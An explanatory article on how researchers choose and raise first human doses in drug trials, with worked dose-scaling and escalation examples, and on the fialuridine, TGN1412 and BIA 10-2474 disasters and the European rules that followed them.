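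Prasad and Makary said the FDA would still ask for two trials in some cases, such as when it is unclear how a drug works. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA has since revised its draft guidance in more cautious terms, setting out circumstances in which firms "may be able to rely on" a single trial.

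The FDA eventually approved thalidomide itself, in July 1998, for a painful complication of leprosy. Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Israel, had given it to patients with that complication as a sedative in 1965, and later studies found that it also healed mouth and throat ulcers in people with HIV. AIDS activists had pressed the FDA to let patients have it before the trials were finished. The approval required doctors and patients to register, and women to show a negative pregnancy test before treatment, repeat the test every month and use two forms of contraception.

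## Choosing and raising the first human doses

The legal definition of phase one gives the usual number of volunteers but not the dose. A first dose that is too high may injure volunteers, and one that is far too low adds months that teach researchers little. Before the trial, researchers have only animal and laboratory results, so they face a problem of scale, as wind tunnel engineers do. They start well below the dose they think is safe, then raise it in steps, checking the results before each increase.

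### From an animal's dose to a person's

FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) sets out the usual way to calculate a starting dose for healthy volunteers. The calculation begins with a result from animal tests called the NOAEL, short for "no observed adverse effect level". This is the largest of the tested doses at which animals of one species show no significant rise in harmful effects over a control group.

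Researchers can't multiply this dose by a person's weight, because small animals generally clear drugs faster for their size. The rates of many body processes are roughly proportional to surface area, and a small body has more surface per kilogram, just as a flask has more wall per litre than a tank. The FDA therefore treats doses as equivalent when they are equal per square metre of body surface.

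A 150-gram rat has a surface of about 0.025 square metres, or one square metre for every 6 kilograms of rat. A 60-kilogram person has about 1.62 square metres, or one for every 37 kilograms. Dividing 37 by 6 gives about 6.2, the number by which researchers divide a rat's dose per kilogram. For a NOAEL of 50 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg) in rats:

- 50 / 6.2 = 8 mg/kg, the equivalent human dose
- 8 / 10 = 0.8 mg/kg, the highest recommended starting dose, after a safety factor of 10
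- 0.8 × 60 = 48 mg for a 60-kilogram person

Scaling by weight alone would have given 300 mg. Firms usually test several species and use the one that gives the lowest human dose, unless they have reason to think another is more relevant. The divisor is 1.8 for dogs and 3.1 for the usual laboratory monkeys, so a NOAEL of 15 mg/kg in dogs also gives a human dose of 8 mg/kg, while 50 mg/kg in monkeys gives 16 mg/kg.

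The safety factor allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the animals, and for harms that animals can't report, such as headaches. The FDA advises a larger factor when the harm rises steeply with dose, comes without warning or is irreversible, or when nobody has tried a drug with the same target in people. The default of 10 is a convention, and the agency calls it "a historically accepted value".

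Converting doses by body size in this way is a form of allometric scaling. The general formula is

human dose = animal dose × (*W*ₐ / *W*ₕ)^(1 − *b*)

where both doses are per kilogram, *W*ₐ and *W*ₕ are the weights of the animal and the person, and *b* is 0.67 for surface area. The highest tolerable doses of a set of cancer drugs fitted 0.75 better. Using that value would raise the human dose by almost 90% for mice and about 60% for rats, and the FDA kept 0.67 partly because it is more cautious.

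Mallillin, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Body Weight*, argue that no single exponent holds for every process in the body. They also use an invented example to show that a good fit among animals can reveal little about people. They plot a drug's clearance, the rate at which the body removes it, for four species. A straight line on logarithmic scales fits the points well and predicts 110 millilitres a minute for a person. But the 95% prediction interval runs from about 6 to 1,970, 18 times lower or higher than the estimate. A safety factor of 10 would not cover an error that large. Real errors may often be smaller, but a straight line can't allow for differences such as dogs' lack of an enzyme that people use to process some drugs.

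### Starting from the smallest effect

The NOAEL can greatly overestimate the safe human dose when a drug barely affects the test animal. Many antibodies attach tightly to a human protein but weakly, or not at all, to the animal version. For proteins heavier than 100,000 daltons, which include ordinary antibodies, the FDA also recommends scaling by weight instead of surface area, which makes a starting dose based on monkey data about three times higher.

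The alternative is the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. To find it, researchers combine animal results with experiments on human cells, including measurements of how much of the drug attaches to its target. In the simplest case, the fraction of the target that the drug occupies is

occupancy = *C* / (*C* + *K*)

where *C* is the drug's concentration and *K* is the concentration that fills half the target.

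Suppose an antibody has a *K* of 0.9 micrograms per millilitre, and its effects begin at 10% occupancy, which requires a concentration of 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. A 60-kilogram person with 3 litres of blood plasma would reach that concentration with 0.3 mg of the drug, or 0.005 mg/kg. Now suppose the NOAEL in monkeys is 20 mg/kg. Scaling by weight and dividing by 10 gives a starting dose of 2 mg/kg, which is 400 times the dose at which effects begin. It would produce a concentration of 40 micrograms per millilitre and an occupancy of about 98%, so the first volunteer would get almost the full effect of the drug.

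A firm bases its starting dose on the MABEL, the active dose or the NOAEL, depending on how well it understands the drug's target and how relevant the animal results are to people. No general rule requires the MABEL for every new drug, but the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) advises that healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose expected to be pharmacologically active. According to EUPATI's *Setting the first-in-human dose*, firms use the MABEL for many biotechnology medicines and where they have identified particular risks. The MABEL became prominent after the antibody TGN1412 injured six volunteers in London in 2006.

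Matsumoto warns in *FIH dose selection beyond MABEL* that a very low starting dose can prolong the trial and leave participants on doses too small to help them. In the example above, a team that started at 0.005 mg/kg would need nine doublings to pass 2 mg/kg.

In 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on estimating the MABEL with computer models of how a drug acts in the body. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) reports that the agency thinks this approach may be especially useful for drugs that activate immune cells or cause them to release signalling chemicals. The FDA presents the draft as part of a move away from choosing first doses from animal toxicity studies.

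### One drug from monkeys to the last dose group

BI 905711 is an antibody designed to make cancer cells in the digestive tract destroy themselves. Earlier drugs that worked similarly had damaged patients' livers. *BI 905711, a TRAILR2/CDH17 Bispecific Antibody, Alone or with Chemotherapy* (Harding, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2026) describes its first trials, in patients with advanced cancer.

The developers compared exposure, the amount of drug in the blood over time, instead of converting the dose by surface area. They chose a starting dose of 0.02 mg/kg every two weeks, at which they expected total exposure to be 650 times lower than in monkeys at the NOAEL. Experiments in mice with human tumours suggested that the best dose would be 0.6 mg/kg, 30 times the starting dose.

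| Dose (mg/kg) | Increase | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | start | 1 |
| 0.06 | 3 times | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 times | 7 |
| 0.6 | 3 times | 8 |
| 1.2 | 2 times | 8 |
| 2.4 | 2 times | 8 |
| 3.6 | 1.5 times | 8 |
| 4.8 | 1.3 times | 7 |

The first two groups had one patient each, so that few people would get a dose too low to help. The dose increases became smaller after 0.6 mg/kg, the dose at which the developers expected the drug to work. During the period set for judging each dose, no patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, which is a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose. Exposure rose in proportion to dose, so if the original prediction was right, the monkeys had tolerated about 2.7 times the exposure that patients got at the top dose.

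An older trial took larger steps. In *A phase I and pharmacokinetic study of amphethinile*, Smith, Ewen and colleagues (1988) gave a new cancer drug to 15 patients. They started at 40 milligrams per square metre of body surface, a tenth of the dose that killed 10% of mice. They measured the drug in patients' blood and aimed for the exposure that mice had at that lethal dose. While exposure was far below the target, they could raise the dose quickly, first fivefold to 200, then to 400 and 800.

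At 800, all six patients felt sick and lethargic, and two needed opiates for severe pain around their tumours. But four of the six had less than half the target exposure, so the team raised the dose to 1,200. Two of the three patients given that dose died within 48 hours, apparently from damage to blood vessels, and the team ended the trial. The mouse target had not predicted this harm. Smith and colleagues still recommended further study of their method because it had shortened the trial considerably.

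In microdosing, at the other extreme, researchers give a tiny amount, typically no more than 100 micrograms and a hundredth of the active dose, and use sensitive instruments to follow it through the body. This can rule out a drug that the body absorbs poorly or removes too fast, but it reveals almost nothing about side effects at useful doses. The body may also handle a larger dose differently. With amphethinile, average exposure roughly quadrupled each time Smith and colleagues doubled the dose between 200 and 800. If exposure had risen in proportion to dose from the results at 200, it would have been about 45 units at 800, but it was 160. The European Medicines Agency therefore applies its guidance on first human trials to the first larger dose after a microdose.

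### One volunteer at a time

Sentinel dosing means giving a new dose to one or a few people and waiting before treating the rest of the group. August, Attarwala and colleagues used it to test Moderna's mRNA-1944 in *A phase 1 trial of lipid-encapsulated mRNA encoding a monoclonal antibody* (2021). The drug carries genetic instructions for making an antibody against chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes.

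The plan called for eight healthy volunteers at each dose. Three of them, called sentinels, received the drug first, one at a time and at least seven days apart, and each stayed in the clinic for 48 hours after treatment. An internal safety team then reviewed their results. If these were acceptable, the other five joined, three on the drug and two on a placebo. Before anyone received a higher dose, an independent committee reviewed seven days of results from the whole group and all results from earlier groups. Each dose therefore took at least four weeks.

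Suppose six people are due to receive a drug, and each has a 50% chance of a severe reaction within a week. Treating them all at once would injure three on average. If researchers treat three sentinels in turn, stop at the first reaction, and treat the other three only if all the sentinels stay well, the average falls to about one. If the chance of a reaction is 10%, the average falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. Sentinel dosing works best against harms that are common and appear quickly. It gives little protection if the harm appears after the waiting period or only after repeated doses, as with BIA 10-2474 in France in 2016.

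The European Medicines Agency advises basing the waiting time on how long the drug stays in the body, how long its effects last and how uncertain its risks are. It also recommends considering a slow infusion instead of a quick injection into a vein, because doctors can stop an infusion partway.

August and colleagues gave single doses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 mg/kg, but not the planned 1.0 mg/kg. The protocol allowed the firm to stop once the drug had the intended effect, and antibody levels had passed the target at every dose. Side effects that the researchers linked to the drug had also become more common, affecting one of six volunteers at each of the two lower doses and all four at 0.6 mg/kg.

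After one volunteer at 0.6 mg/kg had a persistent reaction, the researchers gave six others a steroid before the same dose. Their peak antibody level averaged 6.1 micrograms per millilitre, compared with 10.2 without the steroid. With so few people, chance may explain part of the difference, but the precaution may also have weakened the effect the trial was meant to measure.

### When to stop

Researchers write the stopping rules before the trial so they don't have to decide partway through how much harm is too much. For healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency recommends stopping after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group. "Serious" refers to outcomes such as death, danger to life or a hospital stay, while "severe" describes how intense a reaction is.

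Halstenson, Shamp and colleagues (2016), in *Two randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose-escalation phase 1 studies evaluating BTH1677*, show how much judgement such rules can still require. BTH1677 is a sugar polymer from yeast, intended to help the immune system attack cancer. One group of healthy volunteers had received 2 mg/kg over an hour, and a second group was due to receive 4 mg/kg over the same time. Within 5 to 10 minutes, two volunteers in the second group had flushing, itching, a fast heartbeat and trouble breathing. The staff stopped all three infusions, one of them a placebo, and did not start the fourth. Both volunteers recovered about 10 to 15 minutes later.

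The protocol required dose increases to stop if two people had at least moderate reactions to the drug. Two people did, but the review group decided that the speed of the infusion was to blame and that the rule did not apply. The group had a good argument, because the two volunteers had received only 9% to 14% of the planned amount (about 0.4 to 0.6 mg/kg). This was far less than the previous group had tolerated, but it had entered their blood about twice as fast. When three more volunteers received 4 mg/kg over two hours, none had a reaction that the researchers linked to the drug.

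This evidence is weaker than it looks because, even if speed made no difference and two of the five people were bound to react, there was a one in ten chance that both would be in the fast group. The review group consisted of the lead investigator and three people from the company's clinical team, all of whom may have wanted the trial to continue. The European Medicines Agency now recommends considering independent experts for such groups. It also says researchers should not repeat a dose that triggered a rule against further increases.

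Serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare. Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, cite an analysis of 11,028 people who received drugs at Pfizer's phase one sites between 2004 and 2011. There were 34 serious events, about three per thousand people, and none was life-threatening. We can't tell from these figures how much careful dosing contributed and how much was due to animal tests that had already excluded the most dangerous drugs.

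### What three patients can show

Cancer trials often accept more risk because the patients are already very ill and many cancer drugs are poisonous at useful doses. Traditionally, these trials aimed to find the maximum tolerated dose using a simple rule called 3+3. Karakunnel and colleagues trace this rule to a statistical method from 1948.

The researchers treat three patients at a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get a higher dose. If one has, the researchers treat three more at the same dose, and raise the dose only if none of those three is affected. If two or more patients at a dose are affected, the researchers stop raising the dose and treat further patients at the dose below.

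If each patient has a probability *p* of such a toxicity, all three escape it with probability (1 − *p*)³. Exactly one of the three is affected with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and the next three then escape with probability (1 − *p*)³. The total chance of moving up is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

| Chance of severe toxicity per patient | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
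| 50% | 17% |

Under the rule, a dose that severely harms half of the people who take it has about a one in six chance of passing. The rule can also stop a trial too early. A trial that has to get through six doses that each harm 10% of patients has about a 45% chance of stopping before the end.

If none of three patients has a severe toxicity, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 63%, by the test behind the rule of three. The shortcut 3/*n* is too crude for such small groups. If one of six patients has a severe toxicity, the limit is 58%. None of the seven patients at the top dose of BI 905711 had a dose-limiting toxicity in the assessment period, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 35%.

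The 3+3 rule also depends on which side effects the researchers count as dose-limiting. If Smith and colleagues had used the rule and counted the severe pain at 800, they would not have gone on to 1,200.

### Choosing the next dose with a model

The 3+3 rule uses only the results at the current dose. A model-based design uses the results from every patient so far to estimate how toxicity rises with dose. Harding and colleagues used Bayesian logistic regression with overdose control. In its usual form, the model is

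ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ln α + β ln(*d* / *d*₀)

where *p* is the chance of a dose-limiting toxicity at dose *d*, and *d*₀ is a fixed reference dose. α is the odds of toxicity at the reference dose, and β controls how fast the odds rise. The researchers begin with a range of plausible values for α and β, then give more weight to those that fit each new result. Overdose control excludes any dose that is too likely to be too toxic. A common limit is a 25% chance that the true toxicity rate is above 33%.

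The calculation is easier to follow with only three possible curves. In this invented example, β is 1, so doubling the dose doubles the odds of toxicity.

| | Mild drug | Medium drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity at 1 mg/kg | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| Toxicity at 2 mg/kg | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| Toxicity at 4 mg/kg | 17% | 44% | 76% |
| Probability before the trial | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Probability after three patients at 1 mg/kg without toxicity | 57% | 38% | 6% |

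A dose of 2 mg/kg is too toxic only if the drug is harsh, which now has a probability of 6%, so the researchers may try it. A dose of 4 mg/kg is too toxic if the drug is either medium or harsh, which has a probability of about 43%, so they still may not try that dose.

With a model, researchers can use groups of any size and try doses between the planned ones. The model also avoids a weakness of the 3+3 rule, which treats one case in three patients the same way however much trouble the lower doses caused. But with few patients, the model's result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the team had given the harsh curve a probability of 60% and the others 20% each, the harsh curve's probability would still be about 26% after the same three patients, and 2 mg/kg would be just over the limit. The model also assumes a smooth curve, so it can't predict a new kind of harm that begins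 suddenly at a higher dose.

### From the highest tolerable dose to the best one

Aiming for the highest tolerable dose made sense for traditional chemotherapy, because a larger dose usually killed more cancer cells. Many newer drugs act on one target. Once they occupy nearly all of it, a larger dose may add side effects without much more benefit. By the earlier formula, a concentration of nine times *K* occupies 90% of the target, and doubling the concentration raises occupancy only to about 95%.

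The FDA has therefore encouraged developers to compare several doses before choosing one for larger trials. Harding and colleagues did this with BI 905711. The first part of their trial never reached a maximum tolerated dose, so they randomly assigned 62 more patients to 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 mg/kg every two weeks, or to 0.6 mg/kg weekly for three weeks out of four. Each group had 15 or 16 patients.

Groups of this size can easily rank two doses wrongly. Suppose one dose shrinks tumours in 40% of patients and another in 20%. With 15 patients on each, the worse dose will do at least as well as the better one about 15% of the time. Larger groups would be more reliable but would expose more patients to a drug that may not work. According to Citeline's *US FDA Cancer Drug Dosage Optimization Guidance Will Increase Exposure*, the US National Cancer Institute made this objection to the FDA's draft advice.

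BI 905711 turned out to be such a drug. About 22% of the patients whose response the researchers could assess had stable disease, meaning their tumours neither shrank nor grew much. Harding and colleagues judged the drug's activity limited and did not choose a dose for phase two.

The best dose can also change when patients take other drugs. In a separate trial, Harding and colleagues added BI 905711 to chemotherapy and another cancer drug. Two of the three patients who received 1.2 mg/kg had dose-limiting toxicities: one had liver toxicity and the other had severe diarrhoea. Eight patients had earlier taken the same dose of BI 905711 on its own, and none had a dose-limiting toxicity during the assessment period. The researchers continued the combination at 0.6 mg/kg.

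## First trials that harmed volunteers, and the rules that followed

Mallillin and colleagues list fialuridine, TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 among the drugs that show the limits of scaling doses from animals by body size alone. All three injured people in early trials, but TGN1412 was the only one whose first dose was too high. Fialuridine caused harm after months of treatment, and BIA 10-2474 after several days of repeated doses.

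### Fialuridine

Fialuridine was an experimental drug for hepatitis B, a viral liver infection. Its developers tested it on mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010), a review of that drug and fialuridine, reports that animals given a hundred times the human dose showed no sign of the harm patients later suffered. In a pilot study, 43 patients then took fialuridine for two or four weeks, and doctors found no liver damage at the first examination.

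In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health ran a longer trial. In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver damage and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. The researchers took everyone off the drug, but patients continued to fall ill. Seven had severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, and cells can build it into their DNA. Researchers think this damaged the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Such damage builds up slowly and continues after the patient stops taking the drug.

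The pilot study had enough patients to reveal a common harm that appears quickly. If one patient in ten had fallen ill within four weeks, the chance of seeing at least one case among the 43 patients would have been about 99%. But the harm took about three times that long to appear, so a four-week study could have missed it even with 4,300 patients.

Close monitoring could not protect every patient, because by the time the first one had symptoms, others had already taken a harmful amount. To limit the deaths, the researchers would have had to treat a few patients for several months before starting the rest.

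Researchers later gave fialuridine to woodchucks infected with a hepatitis virus. For eight weeks the treatment seemed to work, and the amount of virus in their blood fell. From the twelfth week the animals lost weight and showed mitochondrial injury, which the earlier animal tests had been too short to detect. By 2010, Attarwala reports, developers of similar hepatitis B drugs were using woodchucks to check for this kind of damage.

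### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of white blood cell. The German firm TeGenero hoped it would mainly stimulate the T cells that restrain the immune system, and so treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys received up to 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks and seemed to tolerate it well.

Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, shows how TeGenero derived the first human dose from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) in monkeys, which was 50 mg/kg. Scaling by body surface area gave a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg. The usual safety factor of 10 would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a factor of 160 and chose 0.1 mg/kg.

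The first dose was therefore 1/500 of the monkeys' NOAEL and 1/160 of the equivalent human dose. FDA slides wrongly give it as 1/160 of the NOAEL, and Karakunnel and colleagues wrongly write that the volunteers received the NOAEL itself, which would have been 500 times the actual dose.

Sims, who worked for the drug firm AstraZeneca and served on an industry taskforce set up after the trial, then calculated how much of its target the drug would fill at 0.1 mg/kg. A 70-kilogram man would receive 7 mg. Dividing that by 2.5 litres of blood plasma gives 2.8 micrograms per millilitre, about ten times the concentration that fills half the target. By the occupancy formula, the drug would fill 10/11 of its target, or about 90%.

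This might be acceptable for an antibody that only blocks its target, but TGN1412 activated its target. For such a drug, Sims thought a first dose should occupy less than 10% of the target receptors, which meant about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the volunteers received. An experiment on human T cells with the mouse antibody TGN1412 was made from pointed to a dose of about 0.003 mg/kg. Attarwala writes that TeGenero took the MABEL into account, but a dose at that level would have been far lower than the one the volunteers received.

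The trial took place on 13 March 2006 in a unit that the contract research firm Parexel rented at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received TGN1412 and two received a placebo. The doctors who treated the six describe what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006). The infusions started at 8 a.m. and were given at 10-minute intervals, so the eighth began about 70 minutes after the first. Headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, so the first volunteer may already have been ill when the last infusion began, as Attarwala reports.

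The men's T cells had released a flood of cytokines, chemicals that cause inflammation. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. Two needed ventilators, and one spent 21 days in intensive care. All six survived, but *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (Wilkinson, 2006) describes effects so severe that fingers and toes had to be amputated.

Having an intensive care unit on the same site probably helped save the men, but the trial staff were poorly prepared. TeGenero's brochure for investigators mentioned the risk of cytokine release, yet the men didn't receive steroids, which suppress inflammation, until about five and a half hours after infusion. Under the trial plan, staff sent the eight-hour blood samples to an outside laboratory, so the results came too late to guide treatment.

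The failure to limit exposure was the easiest to prevent. Every man who received the drug reacted, so if the researchers had first given one man the drug, not the placebo, and waited a day, they would have injured one person instead of six. BMJ's *UK report recommends better planning for phase I drug trials* reports that a Royal Statistical Society working party found the design poorly suited to testing safety.

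The monkey tests also predicted the human reaction poorly. The monkeys' cytokine levels rose moderately, but the animals showed no sign of illness. TeGenero believed that the part of the target outside the cell was identical in monkeys and people. Later researchers questioned this and also found that the two species' T cells differ in how they display the target.

The British government appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff to investigate. The group concluded that TeGenero's tests had met the rules but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", according to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007). By then, a team of 20 British researchers had spent six months working out how to reproduce the reaction in human cells.

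TeGenero may already have had such a test. *Living in LALA land* (Hale, 2024) reproduces a figure from the company's brochure in which human T cells exposed to TGN1412 release large amounts of cytokines. The copy that Duff's group received had this figure blacked out, and Hale writes that the British regulator released it only after years of litigation. No one could have worked out from the figure which dose would be dangerous, because the antibody in the experiment was fixed to a surface instead of floating in blood. But the result was a reason to start at a much lower dose and to treat one person at a time. If Hale is right, the tests had detected the danger and the people who approved the trial failed to act on it.

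### BIA 10-2474

The Portuguese firm Bial developed BIA 10-2474 to block FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like substance the body makes. Bial hoped the drug would treat many conditions, including anxiety, chronic pain and cancer. A French contractor, Biotrial, tested it on healthy volunteers in Rennes. D'Autume and Duhamel investigated the trial for the French government in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (2016).

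Between July and October 2015, eight groups of eight volunteers took single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 mg. In each group, six people took the drug and two took a placebo. Twelve more volunteers took 40 mg twice, about three weeks apart, once with food and once without. Four more groups of eight then took daily doses of 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg for ten days. By the end of the year, 84 people had taken the drug without a serious reaction.

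On 6 January 2016 the next group began taking 50 mg a day. The events that followed took place over little more than a week:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 10 January | One volunteer falls ill after his fifth dose and reaches hospital at about 9.30 p.m. |
| Monday 11 January, from 8 a.m. | Biotrial gives the other seven their sixth dose, which is a placebo for two of them |
| Monday, about 9 a.m. | A Biotrial doctor phones the hospital for news |
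| Monday afternoon | Bial and Biotrial suspend dosing |
| 13 to 15 January | The other five who took the drug go to hospital, four of them with serious neurological symptoms |
| Thursday 14 January | Biotrial formally reports the reaction to the French medicines agency |

The first volunteer went to hospital and died a few days later. Dosing stopped the day after he went to hospital, but only after the others had taken another dose. They had already taken five, so nobody can tell how much harm the sixth did.

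d'Autume and Duhamel found three major failings. Biotrial did not ask about the sick man before it treated the others. It did not tell them about his condition or ask whether they still wanted to take part. Bial and Biotrial also informed the medicines agency too late. Biotrial replied that no rule required it to seek news from the hospital, that the hospital had a duty to inform it, and that at 8 a.m. it knew of no significant new medical facts.

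The last point is weak, because Biotrial could have learned those facts by phoning the hospital an hour earlier. The volunteer had been in a worrying state all night, and the hospital had called its neurologist back at 7.30. Biotrial's own letter to the hospital had mentioned a possible link with the drug. Biotrial's staff told the investigators they had expected the volunteer to return, and that nobody had thought to ask whether dosing should continue.

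The trial plan had a rule to stop raising the dose after severe reactions in at least half of a group, but no rule for stopping treatment within a group. It also set no threshold for "serious" reactions, such as those that put someone in hospital.

Raising the dose from 20 to 50 mg was also questionable, because Bial and Biotrial did not yet have measurements of the drug in the 20 mg group's blood. Some volunteers on 10 mg had reported headaches and disturbed vision. These symptoms passed and did not recur at 20 mg, so the investigators did not think the trial should have been stopped because of them, but they did think Biotrial should have watched later groups more closely for effects on the brain.

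The single dose of 100 mg may have seemed to show that 50 mg a day was safe. If a fraction *f* of the drug remains in the body after a day, the amount present just after the *n*th daily dose *D* is

*D* × (1 − *f*ⁿ) / (1 − *f*)

If the body removed half the drug each day, it would contain about 97 mg after five daily doses of 50 mg, slightly less than after the single dose of 100 mg. If it removed only a fifth each day, it would contain about 168 mg. These rates are invented, but they show why Bial needed the blood measurements.

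The damage might have built up even if the drug itself did not. By the fifth day, each volunteer on the drug had swallowed 250 mg in total, compared with 200 mg over the whole ten days in the previous group. The illness began at about the time their total dose passed the most that anyone on repeated doses had taken before, which is consistent with cumulative harm but doesn't prove it.

The exact cause is still uncertain, but Karakunnel and colleagues report that the drug probably disrupted other brain enzymes that process fats. Experience with similar drugs supports this, because blocking FAAH does not seem dangerous in itself. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two other FAAH blockers that reached phase two with few serious reactions.

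Nevertheless, d'Autume and Duhamel found that the trial's plan broke no rules, and they did not fault the decision to approve it. But they worried about the independence of the local ethics committee. Of the 72 drug trials the committee reviewed from 2013 to 2015, 55 came from Biotrial, and the committee's website directed people who wanted to join phase one trials to the company.

After the report, the French health minister gave Biotrial a month to produce an action plan or lose its licence for phase one trials. She also ordered independent health checks for the 90 people who had taken part, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*. Biotrial rejected the findings and accused the investigators of pressuring people.

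### What the European guidelines changed

Duff's group made 22 recommendations. For risky new drugs, it wanted researchers to treat one person first and wait for any reaction, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. It also wanted regulators to have access to independent experts. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* lists cautious dosing and information sharing as other main themes.

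The European Medicines Agency, then known as the EMEA, issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. The draft asked firms testing high-risk medicines to take care over the first dose, the size of each increase and the interval between volunteers. The TGN1412 trial had gone wrong on these points. But the extra precautions depended on someone recognising the risk beforehand. Bial did not consider BIA 10-2474 high-risk, and the French agency did not challenge that view. Biotrial used sentinels only for the first and smallest dose, and none when it began repeated dosing.

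The agency revised the guideline in 2017, and the new version came into force in February 2018. David Jones, a toxicologist at the British regulator, explained the changes at a conference summarised in *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* (Reijntjes, Albayaty and colleagues, 2018). The table compares the guidelines with what went wrong.

| What went wrong | What the guidelines now ask for | What could still go wrong |
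|---|---|---|
| The first dose of TGN1412 filled about 90% of its target | Start healthy volunteers below the active dose, unless there is a strong reason not to | The firm may misjudge which dose is active |
| Six men received TGN1412 in about an hour | Wait between the first people to receive a dose | The harm may take longer to appear than the researchers wait |
| Bial and Biotrial chose 50 mg without the blood results from 20 mg | Justify each increase, review results as they arrive and check whether the drug builds up | Damage may build up even if the drug does not |
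| The Rennes plan had no rule for stopping within a group | Set stopping rules in advance, including for a single serious reaction | Staff may not learn in time how ill someone is |
| Daily doses of BIA 10-2474 did harm that single doses had not | Set a maximum exposure and length of treatment, normally within what single doses have covered | A safe single exposure may not be safe when repeated |

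A rule to stop after one serious reaction would probably have spared the Rennes volunteers their sixth dose, but it would not have prevented the first five. Sentinels would have helped only if they had taken the drug for at least five days before the others started, which would have added about a week to the trial for each dose tested. The limit based on single doses might not have helped, because 50 mg a day stays within it in the example above, where the body removes half the drug each day.

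The revised guideline puts more weight on understanding how a drug works, but does not require more animal tests. Jones thought Bial's trial plan had provided too little information about how its drug worked, though d'Autume and Duhamel, who saw the full application, had judged the animal and laboratory data sufficient. Jones also criticised a common belief that an effect shouldn't count as harmful if it comes from the drug's intended action. TGN1412 was designed to activate T cells, so anyone who held that belief could easily have dismissed the rise in the monkeys' cytokines.

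The guidelines offer little protection against a slow-acting harm like fialuridine's. They limit how long volunteers take a drug in early trials, which protects those volunteers but means such a harm will first appear in later trials.

### How often volunteers come to harm

Disasters like these are rare. In their 2015 analysis of Pfizer's healthy volunteers, Emanuel and colleagues found about three serious events per thousand people and no deaths. Karakunnel and colleagues add that 85% of all the side effects were mild and only about half were related to the drug or trial procedures. They also cite a 1989 British survey of more than 8,000 volunteers over a year, in which about 0.04%, or roughly three people, had potentially life-threatening reactions. A later review of 475 trials found that the typical trial had no serious events.

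By the rule of three, no deaths among Pfizer's 11,028 volunteers would suggest a death rate of at most about 1 in 3,700. But that calculation assumes that volunteers are harmed independently of one another, and a single bad drug can harm several at once, as TGN1412 did when it injured all six people who took it in one morning. For this kind of risk, the number of trials matters more than the number of people. If 11,000 volunteers took part in 400 trials without a disaster, that would suggest only a disaster rate of at most about 1 in 130 trials.

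The figures have other weaknesses. Pfizer is a large company that ran these trials at its own specialised sites, so its record may be better than average. Volunteers may also under-report side effects, according to research that d'Autume and Duhamel cite. Under-reporting probably affects the count of headaches more than the count of hospital stays.

### Who carries the risk

A healthy volunteer takes a risk and gets no medical benefit, while the possible gains go to future patients and the drug firm. The risk is easier to defend if the drug may offer something new. Some experts doubted that BIA 10-2474 offered anything new, and Jones noted that other drugs of its type had generally failed to help patients.

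For drugs that act on the immune system, Duff's group suggested it might be better to start with patients. Patients at least have the disease the research is meant to treat, but the first doses are usually too small to help them. Reijntjes and colleagues also report that taking part may exclude patients from later trials of more promising drugs. TeGenero had chosen healthy men partly because it expected them to be at less risk, and partly because illness and other medicines would make the results harder to interpret.

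Most healthy volunteers take part at least partly for money. Critics fear that payment leads people to ignore risks or hide medical problems that would exclude them. Karakunnel and colleagues cite a review that found that volunteers also want to contribute to science, help others or get access to health care, and that most weigh the risks carefully. But these findings come mostly from the volunteers' own accounts, and people may prefer not to say that they took part for the money.

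Cutting the payment would not make a trial any safer, and people who still needed the money would take the same risk for less. Ethics committees can avoid part of this problem by deciding whether the risk would be acceptable for an unpaid volunteer before they look at the fee. A large bonus for finishing the trial also gives volunteers a reason to hide symptoms such as a headache or blurred vision, which in a trial like the one in Rennes could be the first warning. A firm can reduce this incentive by paying in full anyone who leaves because of a side effect, although some people may then invent one.

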